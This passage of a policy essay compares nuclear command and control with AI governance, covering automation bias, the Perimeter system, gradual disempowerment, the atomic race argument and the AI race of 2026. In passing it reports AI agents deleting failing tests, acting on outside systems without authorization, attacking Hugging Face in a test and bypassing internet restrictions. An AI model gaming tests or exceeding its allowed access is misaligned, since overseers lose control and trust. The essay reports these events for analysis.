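A programmer could have written a rule that five missiles are too few to be a real attack, but only by thinking of the case in advance, whereas Petrov thought of it while the siren was sounding. That is a good argument for having a person there, though popular accounts in which he single-handedly saved the world exaggerate his role. He had no authority to launch anything, and the general staff and the Soviet leader would still have had to act on his report, perhaps after waiting for radar confirmation.

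Which person was there also mattered. Petrov believed that his colleagues, who were soldiers by training, would have passed the alarm on, and he credited his own doubts partly to his civilian education. If he was right, having a human in the sequence was enough only because that human had knowledge the machine lacked and was willing to contradict it.

### Who answers for the decision

Responsibility for an American nuclear launch is concentrated in the president, who has sole authority to order one. The defence secretary can advise him but has no veto, and an officer may refuse an order only if it is clearly illegal. A two-person rule prevents a missile officer from launching alone, but no such rule applies to the president. Gibbons notes that members of Congress have proposed laws to limit his power to use nuclear weapons first, that most Americans tell pollsters they are uncomfortable with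 it, and that some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch.

Sole authority makes it easy to name the person responsible but very hard to hold him to account. Nobody has time to examine his reasons beforehand, and after a large nuclear war there might be no court or electorate left to judge him.

Gibbons's comparison between the president and the head of an AI company is weaker on whether they decide alone. A company head has a board, and staff who test the model, and both have much longer than six minutes to object. But these checks can be weak. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned within five days, after most employees threatened to leave.

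Launching a missile and releasing a model also differ in how reversible they are. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile. If a model runs on a company's own computers, the company can withdraw it within hours. But once people have downloaded a model, the company cannot get the copies back, which makes this kind of release much closer to a launch.

If someone uses a released model to kill, the killer is responsible, and the company may be too if it ignored an obvious danger. Responsibility is harder to assign when a system does something that neither its user nor its developer wanted or foresaw. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that machines that learn can behave in ways their makers cannot predict, so blaming the makers would be unfair.

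The gap in responsibility is narrower than it looks. A developer who releases a system without knowing what it will do can be blamed for that choice, just as a man who drives blindfolded cannot excuse himself by saying he did not know whom he would hit. Some systems tested with reasonable care will still cause harm. The law already handles such accidents in other industries, often by making a company pay for the damage even if it was not at fault.

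In armies, the difficulty may lie more in how people treat failure. Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues (2025), in *Myth, Power, and Agency*, describe how militaries and technology companies now speak of war zones as laboratories. Their co-author Marijn Hoijtink argues that this attitude protects the work from criticism, because a failed experiment counts as a lesson for the next one. That may be reasonable when a drone crashes in a field, but it is a poor answer to the family of someone the experiment killed.

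General George Lee Butler, the last head of the American Strategic Air Command, shows what taking responsibility can involve. In a 1999 speech that Angry Planet quotes, he said that the war plan he inherited covered 12,500 targets and that different groups had worked on different parts of it. He doubted that anyone had ever examined every target. To the horror of his staff, he decided to examine them all himself, because he did not see why having many targets should make him feel less responsible for each one. At five minutes a target, this would take about 130 eight-hour days. Angry Planet argues that an AI system could scan the list in an instant but would never feel what Butler felt. A more practical difference is that Butler could explain his findings to others, and he later told the public that much of what he had taken on faith was wrong.

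### When an approval is not a decision

A person can have formal authority and still leave the decision to a machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine reports or recommends even when other evidence contradicts it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 1999 with students doing a simulated flying task, some of whom had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, these students missed it about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for students without an aid. When the aid made a recommendation that the instruments showed was wrong, about 65% of its users followed it anyway.

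Automation bias has also contributed to deaths in war. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery near the Kuwait-Iraq border shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both men aboard. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The American crew made the final decision, but they had only about a minute and little reason to disagree with the computer. The Tornado had also failed to identify itself as friendly, so automation bias was not the only cause.

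The officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names in Gaza raise the same problem. A fair test of their review is whether they approve wrong recommendations less often than right ones. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and an officer approves 98% of both kinds. He approves 882 right ones and 98 wrong ones, so 10% of his approvals are wrong, the same error rate as without his review. If he caught half of the wrong ones, that share would fall to about 5%.

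An army could measure this by adding known mistakes to the list, much as airports add images of weapons to X-rays of luggage to test screeners. An officer who approves most of the planted mistakes contributes little beyond a signature. Similarly, a president who hears a 30-second briefing and chooses from options that others wrote years earlier has legal control, but we do not know how often he would reject a mistaken warning.

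### Perimeter

People often cite a Soviet system called Perimeter, or the "Dead Hand", as proof that a machine can already start a nuclear war. Its purpose was to guarantee retaliation if an American attack killed the Soviet leaders. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from a handful of people, chiefly Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet command systems, and the journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed him and others for his book *The Dead Hand* (2009). By their account, Perimeter went into service in the mid-1980s and worked like this:

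1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on and so gave permission in advance for a launch.
2. Sensors checked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checked whether its links to the high command still worked.
4. If there had been explosions and the links were dead, a few officers in a deep bunker received the authority to launch.
5. If they used it, special rockets took off and broadcast launch orders to the missiles that had survived.

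In this version, people made both the first and the last decision. Hoffman reports that the Soviet Union also considered a fully automatic system but rejected it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still on duty, but the public does not know whether officers still sit in the bunker or how the software has changed. Russia's former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand during a public quarrel with Donald Trump in 2025. His remark shows that the system's reputation is useful as a threat, but does not reveal how the system works.

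Perimeter may even have given Soviet leaders more time to decide. A leader who fears that the first warhead will kill him has to launch on warning or risk never retaliating. If he knows that others will retaliate after his death, he can wait to see whether the alarm is false. Automating one step can therefore give people more control over another, so less automation may not always be safer.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government will hand a launch decision to AI. Any democratic leader who proposed it would face a public outcry, since only 3% of Americans think we should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share that power, and China's system reserves it for the chairman. The argument seems right about the final launch order. In 2019 two American analysts, Adam Lowther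 and Curtis McGiffin, proposed an AI system whose responses the president would choose beforehand, and the idea drew wide criticism. But the argument does not cover software that sorts the satellite data or drafts the briefing, which would affect the decision even if a human still made it.

### A prior choice and a machine's own steps

Even a fully automatic Perimeter would have carried out a choice that people had already made, to launch if certain signals arrived and others stopped. The rule could have failed, for example if an accident at a missile base had looked like an attack just as communication links went down. But the rule was fixed, so the people in charge could read it beforehand and argue about such cases.

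By contrast, an AI agent chooses its own steps, which people may not have anticipated. An agent told to make a program pass its tests might fix the bug, or it might delete the failing test. In several incidents in 2026, agents being tested acted on outside systems without authorization. People chose to build and run those agents, so human agency had not disappeared, but no person chose those particular acts.

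Mallory Stewart, a former American arms control official, described another difference in an interview with Angry Planet. Nuclear programmes change, but the weapon's underlying capacity does not keep evolving as AI's does. Safeguards that worked for one AI model may fail for its successor, whereas a warhead that engineers understood last year will behave the same way this year.

Some people object to a machine taking a human's place even if it performs better. In Lieber Institute's *Life, Love & Lethality* (2023), the lawyers Helen Durham and Kobi Leins suggest that creating life, loving and killing are deeply human acts. They observe that in vitro fertilisation and gene editing led to long public debates involving ethicists, religious groups and legislators, while automated killing has had no comparable debate. The precedent does not show which way a debate on automated killing would go.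 Many societies have decided that technology may help create life, and about eight million people have been born through in vitro fertilisation. This is consistent with Durham and Leins's position, since they call for a debate rather than a particular outcome.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a way of losing agency in which no machine seizes power and no single decision matters very much. Their argument has six steps:

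1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
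5. A loss of influence in one system spreads to the others, as when rich companies use their money to shape laws.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

The second step is the most original. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, a share that Kulveit and colleagues describe as remarkably stable for over a century. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Businesses supply coffee because people have money to pay for it, and people have money mainly because someone needs their work. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' wages has a strong reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If it were funded by taxes on AI companies instead, it would have much less reason to listen to its citizens.

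This could happen while people remained well off. For example, an economy might produce 100 units a year and pay 60 of them to workers. If AI made the economy ten times as large while the workers' share fell to 6%, they would still receive 60 units and, if prices stayed the same, be no poorer. But with a much smaller share of income, they would have far less influence on what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and think that rapid growth might hide it. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities.

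Nuclear weapons offer a partial precedent for the second step. A government that wanted to fight a large war used to need millions of soldiers and factory workers, who could refuse to take part. In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), Elaine Scarry argued that nuclear weapons remove this check, because a few people can destroy another country without anyone else's consent. Citizens lost the power to refuse because their government no longer needed them for that purpose, although it still needed them for nearly everything else.

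The thesis is hard to act on because there is no dangerous system to switch off. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintended result of many agents and many small disruptions. Society would therefore have to manage much of the risk after AI is developed, by deciding how to adopt it and making sure that people can still meet their needs.

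In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios treat technology as the main actor and people as bystanders. He points out that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as strikes, political movements and open conflict. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

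Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this. They argue that people might notice the problem and still fail to stop it, because companies that profit from replacing workers would use their wealth to influence government and public opinion. They also argue that employers who refused to replace their workers would lose business to competitors who replaced theirs. The next section examines this claim.

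The disagreement is largely about timing. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and people would lose this leverage. Jedlička's opposition would therefore have to come early, while most people still have jobs and taxes to withhold. There is some historical support for his view, since workers in the nineteenth century organised long before machines could replace them. But people who still have their jobs and are getting richer may see little reason to fight.

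Some humans might also keep their power by owning the AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues accept that power could end up with a small group of people, but think it could also pass to AI systems. If a small group held it, the danger would be a very unequal society, which is an old problem with some old remedies. Neither outcome is close to certain. The argument depends on AI becoming better and cheaper than people at nearly all mental work, and the steady 60% share suggests that earlier machines always left people with something else to do. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those machines took over narrow tasks, and make the reasonable but unproven prediction that AI might take over the new tasks too.

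### What states have promised

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Peru, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time that the leaders of the two countries had made such a statement together. The General Assembly took up the subject a year later, and other states have added promises and appeals since:

| Date | Who | What people should control |
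|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Britain, France and the United States | All actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons |
| November 2024 | China and the United States | The decision to use them |
| December 2025 | 118 states in the General Assembly | Nuclear command, control and communications systems |
| October 2026 | India | The decision to use them |
| December 2026 | The 75 parties to the nuclear ban treaty | Other states' nuclear weapons |

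The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States among the opponents. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that all the nuclear weapon states either opposed the resolution or abstained.

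A vote against the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) does not show that a state wants a machine to launch its missiles. Britain, France and the United States had made a promise similar to the resolution's three years earlier. The preamble also reaffirms that eliminating nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use, and a government that relies on deterrence might reject that claim whatever it thinks about AI. The American delegation said a companion resolution on military AI risked leading to centralized global control of the technology. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* treats the vote on the nuclear resolution as part of the same outlook.

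Talks have continued on both subjects. In June 2026 states held the first UN meeting devoted to military AI, a three-day exchange in Geneva that *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes as informal. The nuclear resolution put its subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). In that session, India endorsed the principle that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (News India Times, 2026). On 4 December the members of the ban treaty called on nuclear states to ensure human control, but all nine of those states had stayed away from the conference, according to *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

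In these texts, "control" can mean very different amounts of human involvement. Under the Biden–Xi wording, software could detect an attack, judge that it was real and recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order. The 2022 promise is much stronger because it also applies to the actions that inform the decision. The Assembly's resolution covers whole systems and calls for "human control and oversight", but a general who read one report a month about a system could claim to oversee it.

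None of these promises sets a minimum time for the decision or requires that the person have information from a source other than the machine. A rival also could not easily check whether a state was keeping its word, since a command post looks much the same from outside whether a person or a machine is reading the satellite data. The promises are still worth having because they make it harder for an official to propose an automatic launch system openly, and they give the states something to define more precisely later.

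### Whether people deserve the trust

All this assumes that human control makes nuclear war less likely, but the record is mixed. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships were dropping small practice charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow. According to Vadim Orlov, an officer aboard, the exhausted captain thought that war might have begun and ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped to calm him down. In Orlov's account, human judgement both created the danger and ended it. Others who were there doubt that the captain came so close to firing.

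Human decisions had also put the submarine there, since Khrushchev chose to send missiles to Cuba and Kennedy chose to confront him at sea. Butler came to believe that the huge arsenals of the Cold War owed as much to fear, ignorance, greed and ego as to theories of deterrence. In November 1979, human error put a training exercise into the live American warning system, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers discovered the mistake within minutes by checking the satellites and radars directly.

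We should be careful about drawing comfort from these stories. If someone in Arkhipov's position had failed, there might be no historians to record it, so the cases we know about are bound to be those in which somebody succeeded. We can learn from them that human judgement can prevent a disaster, but not how often it would.

The Nobel laureates in Chicago asked for human control over AI, but they also took human fallibility seriously and called on nuclear states to require at least two people for any decision to use nuclear weapons. If each person had a one-in-ten chance of wrongly approving a launch, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of both doing so would be one in 100. In practice their mistakes would be linked, because both would probably hear the same briefing and might look at the same faulty screen. A second person helps most if they have a separate source of information.

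Requiring two people to approve a nuclear launch weakens deterrence. If each would independently approve a justified retaliation 90% of the time, both would do so only 81% of the time, and a rival might notice that retaliation is less likely. This drawback is much smaller for a decision to use nuclear weapons first, when nobody is attacking and there is time to talk. The proposals in Congress cover only first use, which makes them easier to defend.

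Petrov, Arkhipov and the officers of 1979 all helped by doubting an alarm or holding someone back. Their record is better evidence for giving people the power to stop a launch than for giving one person the power to order it. Software could do the same, for instance by warning a president that an enemy would be unlikely to begin a war with five missiles. Letting software raise such doubts would be safer than letting it dismiss them, but if it raised none, a president who had learned to rely on it might take that as proof that an attack was real.

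## The race argument and the builders' freedom to stop

People who build a dangerous technology often say that they have no real choice, because somebody worse would build it if they did not. Written out, the argument is:

1. Someone will build the technology whatever we do.
2. A rival may build it before us.
3. That would be worse than our building it first.
4. Therefore we must build it.

The conclusion of the race argument follows only if we also have no other way to stop the rival, such as an agreement or a threat, and our own effort does not make the rival's success more likely. Physicists made this argument about Germany in 1939, and officials and company heads now make it about AI. We know how the first race turned out, so we can check each premise against it.

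### Szilárd's attempt at secrecy

Leó Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933, six years before anyone knew it would work in uranium. He applied for a patent and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Katja Grace's study of him, notes that the patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military.

News of fission reached Szilárd in New York in January 1939. He wanted to ask Enrico Fermi and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie to keep quiet about chain reactions, but a bad cold delayed him. Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of the possibility of a chain reaction independently within about a week. Szilárd eventually persuaded Fermi to hold back. Joliot-Curie's team refused and published in *Nature*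 in March and April. On 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a project in their war office followed immediately. Grace concludes that the French publication led several powers to start nuclear programmes.

Szilárd had more success afterwards. Fermi agreed not to publish his finding that graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor, and in 1940 Szilárd persuaded the physicist Louis Turner to delay a paper on what we now call plutonium. The Germans had measured graphite badly and relied instead on heavy water, which came from a single plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. But Soviet scientists published accurate measurements of graphite, and the Germans seem not to have noticed, so Fermi's paper might not have helped them either. Grace thinks Szilárd probably slowed the German project, but that this may have made little difference because the project was far behind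 for other reasons.

The first premise was therefore true of the idea, which several people were bound to have once they knew about fission, but much less true of a bomb by 1945. Five powers worked on a bomb during the war, and only the United States finished one. Even the American work was held back for three years by a badly run committee, whose chairman filed away a British report showing that a bomb was feasible. The programme grew after Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied to the report. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the Americans would have had a bomb during the war without British help.

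A delay of a year or two would probably have meant that nobody had a nuclear weapon to use in the Second World War. The American success also strengthened the first premise for other governments. They had hesitated to pay for a weapon that might prove impossible, and the Soviet Union greatly expanded its programme after Hiroshima showed that one could be built.

### What the Allies knew about Germany

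In 1939 the second premise was reasonable. The New York Review of Books notes that German chemists had discovered fission and that the Allies had worrying evidence of German interest in heavy water. Germany had an early start, some outstanding physicists and enough industry. It later spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. In April 1942 a German experimental reactor produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before an American one did.

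But during 1942 the German authorities decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb, and their scientists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. By Ord's figures, the United States spent about $15 million on its programme before September 1942 and $1.8 billion from then until it dropped the bombs. So it spent about 99% of the money when Germany had already decided against such an effort or was about to.

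The Allies could have learned sooner that Germany was not close to building a bomb. Ord is puzzled by how little they spied on the German programme before D-Day, given that fear of it was a main reason for their own. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), British atomic scientists knew by the summer of 1943 that Germany was not going to get a bomb, but they made no great effort to tell their American colleagues, who did not accept what they were told. Employment on the Manhattan Project peaked at about 125,000 in June 1944. That November, an American intelligence mission found German papers in Strasbourg that showed how little progress Germany had made.

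The same newsletter's claim that the German scientists quietly played down the bomb to keep it from Hitler is doubtful. The British interned ten of them after Germany's defeat and secretly recorded their conversations. According to Bernstein and Cassidy, the men had believed they were far ahead, heard the news from Hiroshima with disbelief, and then came up with this flattering explanation for their failure.

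The third premise is the easiest to accept. A world in which only Hitler had the bomb would have been terrible, and Ord judges that racing was a reasonable way to prevent it, even though signs of American work slightly accelerated the German programme. But the work continued after the Allies knew that Germany had no bomb, when this reason no longer applied.

### Rotblat, Franck and Wiener

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, took the race argument literally. In a passage quoted in *leaving manhatten project* (Miller, 2005), he recalled convincing himself that the Allies needed the bomb only to deter Germany from using one, and that they should never use it themselves, even against the Germans. At Los Alamos he saw how slow and expensive the work was even for the Americans, and began to doubt that Germany could be ahead. *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood,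 2009) quotes him saying that he stayed, unhappily, in case the Germans found a shortcut. He resigned when he learned, towards the end of 1944, that they had given up on building a bomb long before.

Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project for moral reasons, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*. In his 1985 article *Leaving the bomb project*, he asked why the others had stayed. Most of those he had talked to wanted to see whether the bomb would work and thought the debate about its use could wait. Some believed it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few feared for their careers. None of these reasons concerned a German bomb. Rotblat agreed to tell colleagues that he was leaving for personal reasons, so his departure could not prompt others to follow.

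Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory tried to change the policy. In June 1945 a committee under James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany when the Nazis took power, argued against a surprise attack on Japan. The committee accepted that fear of Germany had justified the hurry, but warned that other countries would have bombs within a few years and that an unannounced attack would destroy the trust needed to prevent an arms race. It proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island in front of observers from many countries. Four leading scientists who advised the government reluctantly concluded that no demonstration was likely to end the war. Szilárd and 69 others then signed a petition to President Truman, but it never reached him.

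Franck's committee understood that a rival's effort depends partly on one's own, which the race argument leaves out. But the government had deliberately kept most scientists out of policy decisions since 1941. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a study of these failures by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis. He accepts that people need to understand an institution to influence it, but is not fully convinced by their stronger claim that only those who make the decisions can reliably affect them. That claim does seem to go too far, since Szilárd and Oliphant both changed what governments did. However, they did so by persuading governments to build, which wartime officials were already inclined to do.

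After the war, Norbert Wiener refused to give a copy of a wartime report to an engineer working on guided missiles. *The Atlantic* published his reply in January 1947 under the title *A Scientist Rebels*. Wiener wrote that the bombing of Hiroshima had shown scientists that handing over information was not always innocent, and that he would publish nothing more that could do harm in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". He admitted that the engineer could get the report elsewhere, so refusing to send it was mainly a protest, but he was also withholding his future help, which nobody could fully replace.

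Each of the builders could leave or refuse, but none of them could stop the project. The argument "if I don't, someone else will" relies partly on that. The effect of refusing is the difference between what a person would have done and what their replacement does. It may be close to nothing for a junior physicist and very large for the only person who knows how to solve a problem. Refusing in public can also change what other people do, but Rotblat had to give up that option.

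Drawing a general law from a single case would be rash. Ord treats the war as something of a natural experiment, because five powers attempted the bomb and got different results. Comparing their attempts helps in judging which technical steps were hard, but it helps less with the race argument, because the attempts took place in the same war and were not independent. Britain and America shared their work, the Soviet Union stole from both, and each country acted partly on what it thought the others were doing.

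### A race as a game

Game theory can show when the race argument works. Take two sides that each choose to race or to stop. If both stop, each gets 0. Winning is worth 10 and losing costs 10, and if both race each has an even chance of winning, so these cancel out. Racing may also cause a catastrophe that costs each side 100, with probability p if one side races and q if both do. One side's expected results are then:

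| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We stop | 0 | −10 − 100p |
| We race | 10 − 100p | −100q |

Against a rival who stops, racing is better if p is below 0.10. Against a rival who races, it is better if q exceeds p by less than 0.10. The numbers are invented, but three sets of them give very different games:

| | Race / stop if rival stops | Race / stop if rival races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
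| p = 0.05, q = 0.10 | 5 / 0 | −10 / −15 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| p = 0.20, q = 0.25 | −10 / 0 | −25 / −30 | Do what the rival does |
| p = 0.20, q = 0.35 | −10 / 0 | −35 / −30 | Stop, whatever the rival does |

With the lowest risks, racing is dominant, meaning that it is better whatever the other side does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race and get −10 although both would have preferred to stop and get 0. Each side gains by breaking a promise to stop, so they need an agreement that someone can enforce.

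When p is 0.20 and q is 0.25, neither side wants to race alone or to be the only one to stop, which makes this an assurance problem. If r is the chance that the rival will stop, racing gives −25 + 15r and stopping gives −30 + 30r, so stopping is better when r is above one third. Each side needs only moderate confidence that the other will stop, and has no reason to cheat once it believes the other has stopped.

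When q rises to 0.35, stopping is the dominant strategy. A second racer adds so much danger that losing the race is better than joining it, so anyone who still says "we must race because they are racing" has misjudged their own interests.

The game also helps explain why the Manhattan Project continued without a German rival. When p is small, racing against a side that has stopped still yields 5, because winning has value in itself. Rotblat put no value on winning, so for him the 10 becomes 0, racing alone yields −5, and he was right to leave. People who agreed with him about Germany could still disagree about whether an American monopoly was desirable.

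The two sides may also disagree about the danger. If one side believes the lowest risk estimates in the table, it will race whatever happens. If the other believes that p is 0.20 and q is 0.25, it will race too, though it expects a result of −25. The cautious side would therefore benefit from giving its rival any good evidence that the danger is real.

The results also depend heavily on the stakes. If losing costs 50 instead of 10, the last row of the table changes: against a racing rival, racing gives −55 and stopping gives −70. Stopping is then no longer dominant, and the two sides are back to an assurance problem. Officials can therefore make a race look rational by describing defeat as unbearable, without showing that the technology is any safer.

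### The race for AI in 2026

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his employees and has compared himself to Szilárd, according to the Foreign Affairs essay that Minval Politika published in Russian. The comparison is ambiguous because Szilárd both tried to slow the bomb down and helped persuade Roosevelt to start work on it.

Premises 1 and 2 look strong for AI. Several companies in at least two countries are building frontier models, and unlike the Germans in 1944, they are certainly in the race. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14.

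The third premise depends on how much the winner gains. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises the Trump administration's 2025 action plan, "Winning the AI Race", for treating AI as a contest with a single finish line. AI improves continuously and rivals can copy it, whereas a bomb either explodes or does not. CNAS (2025) argues that the country that builds the best model first may not be the one that gains most from AI. The Asia Society adds that even America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. If a lead in AI gives the winner only a few months of better software, it does not justify much risk.

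Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang disagree in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They think the first state to have superintelligence might gain a "strategic monopoly" on power, for example by finding a rival's nuclear submarines or building a missile defence that works. Much of the disagreement about racing is about whether any level of AI capability would give a state such a monopoly. Nobody has shown that one would, but leaders who fear it may act as though it would.

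Companies have also used the race argument against their own safety rules. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The mood changed in the summer, after AI agents from OpenAI attacked the software company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it suspended part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of one kind until 28 August. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Unlike Rotblat, he gave his reasons in public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for outside evaluators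 inside the companies, an industry agreement on pace, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk posted his support.

OpenAI then announced a much broader pause after an agent in training bypassed restrictions on its internet access. The company said it would halt other training and tool use with its most capable models until it had better safeguards (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). It also shelved a model planned for October, which had not reliably stayed within its set limits in tests.

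The pauses show that a leading company can stop, at least for a while, without waiting for its rivals. But they are weak evidence that companies would stop for everyone's sake. A model that ignores its limits exposes its developer to lawsuits and angry customers, so pausing may have been the best choice whatever competitors did. By early October there was no industry-wide slowdown. Anthropic released a new flagship model ten days after Amodei's essay, and Google announced one on 30 September. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that a general slowdown was unnecessary, although his company had delayed a model over safety concerns.

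The American government refused to slow down. President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and a few days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, September 2026). On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Nation finds a parallel in its own editorial of October 1945, which observed that leaders' immediate fear of an enemy was politically stronger than their distant fear of atomic destruction.

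Gibbons objects to the Manhattan Project framing partly because she thinks the government needs to create space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. A wartime crash programme is a poor model for that, since its managers worked in secret and wanted a result as soon as possible. Lawfare makes a related criticism, that talk of a race leads people to treat modest benefits as absolute demands and to exempt AI from the cost-benefit analysis that other technologies receive. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* notes that the bomb gave America enormous influence, but that the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than ever before. Kennedy put the chance of war over Cuba at between one in three and even.

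The historian Adam Tooze finds the framing too comforting. *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026) argues that people choose analogies whose endings they already know, and in this one the West manages the arms race and wins the Cold War. In a column published in Arabic by the newspaper Al Bayan, Tooze also notes that the people in charge this time are businessmen with huge conflicts of interest. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for a slower pace, critics immediately suspected them of wanting rules that would protect their position.

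The suspicion is understandable. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* reports that Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, leaving its founders and employees with a combined $433 billion. But a company can profit from a rule that is also a good idea, so a more useful test is whether the rule binds the company that proposed it. A rule giving evaluators real access would, while a licence that only the largest firms could afford would mainly bind their competitors.

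### Why the Baruch Plan failed

If the AI race is an assurance problem, or a prisoner's dilemma that needs enforcement, the obvious remedy is an international agreement. Governments tried to reach one on nuclear weapons almost as soon as the weapons existed.

Niels Bohr wanted to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready. Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt and that Churchill then blocked the idea. But Roosevelt may have agreed only out of politeness, because in September 1944 he and Churchill signed a note that rejected Bohr's proposal and ordered enquiries into his activities. Ord thinks telling the Soviets would have done little harm, since their spies had already obtained much of the secret, but neither leader knew that.

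In March 1946 an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would control uranium and run every dangerous nuclear activity. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and his version let the United States keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union proposed that states first ban and destroy the weapons and then discuss inspection. At the end of the year Baruch's plan won ten votes on the UN's atomic energy commission, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan failed because it needed Soviet agreement.

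Hatz reports two explanations for the plan's failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame the growing Cold War, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues stress that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. These explanations fit together in the game, where each side wanted the other to stop first, and whichever stopped first would have been left with the worst result if the other had cheated. Stalin had also ordered an all-out effort in August 1945 to build a bomb, so he may never have intended to accept the plan.

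Zaidi and Dafoe still think that radical schemes can win broad support in the face of such a threat, though they write in their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), that this support "can be tenuous and cynical". For AI, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that no rival will consider a plan fair if it locks in one country's lead. They contrast the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. This precedent is discouraging because reaching that point took more than 20 years and a crisis over Cuba. American and Chinese leaders did agree in September 2026 to hold talks on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The agreement does not limit anyone's work on AI, but a cautious side would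 want to share information about accidents with a less cautious one.

### What inspectors could count

Altman and others have suggested an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was founded in 1957. The agency's inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting material from reactors to bombs, but the agency does not disarm anyone. Inspectors compare a state's records with their own measurements, seal containers and leave cameras running. They work with definite quantities, and treat about eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb.

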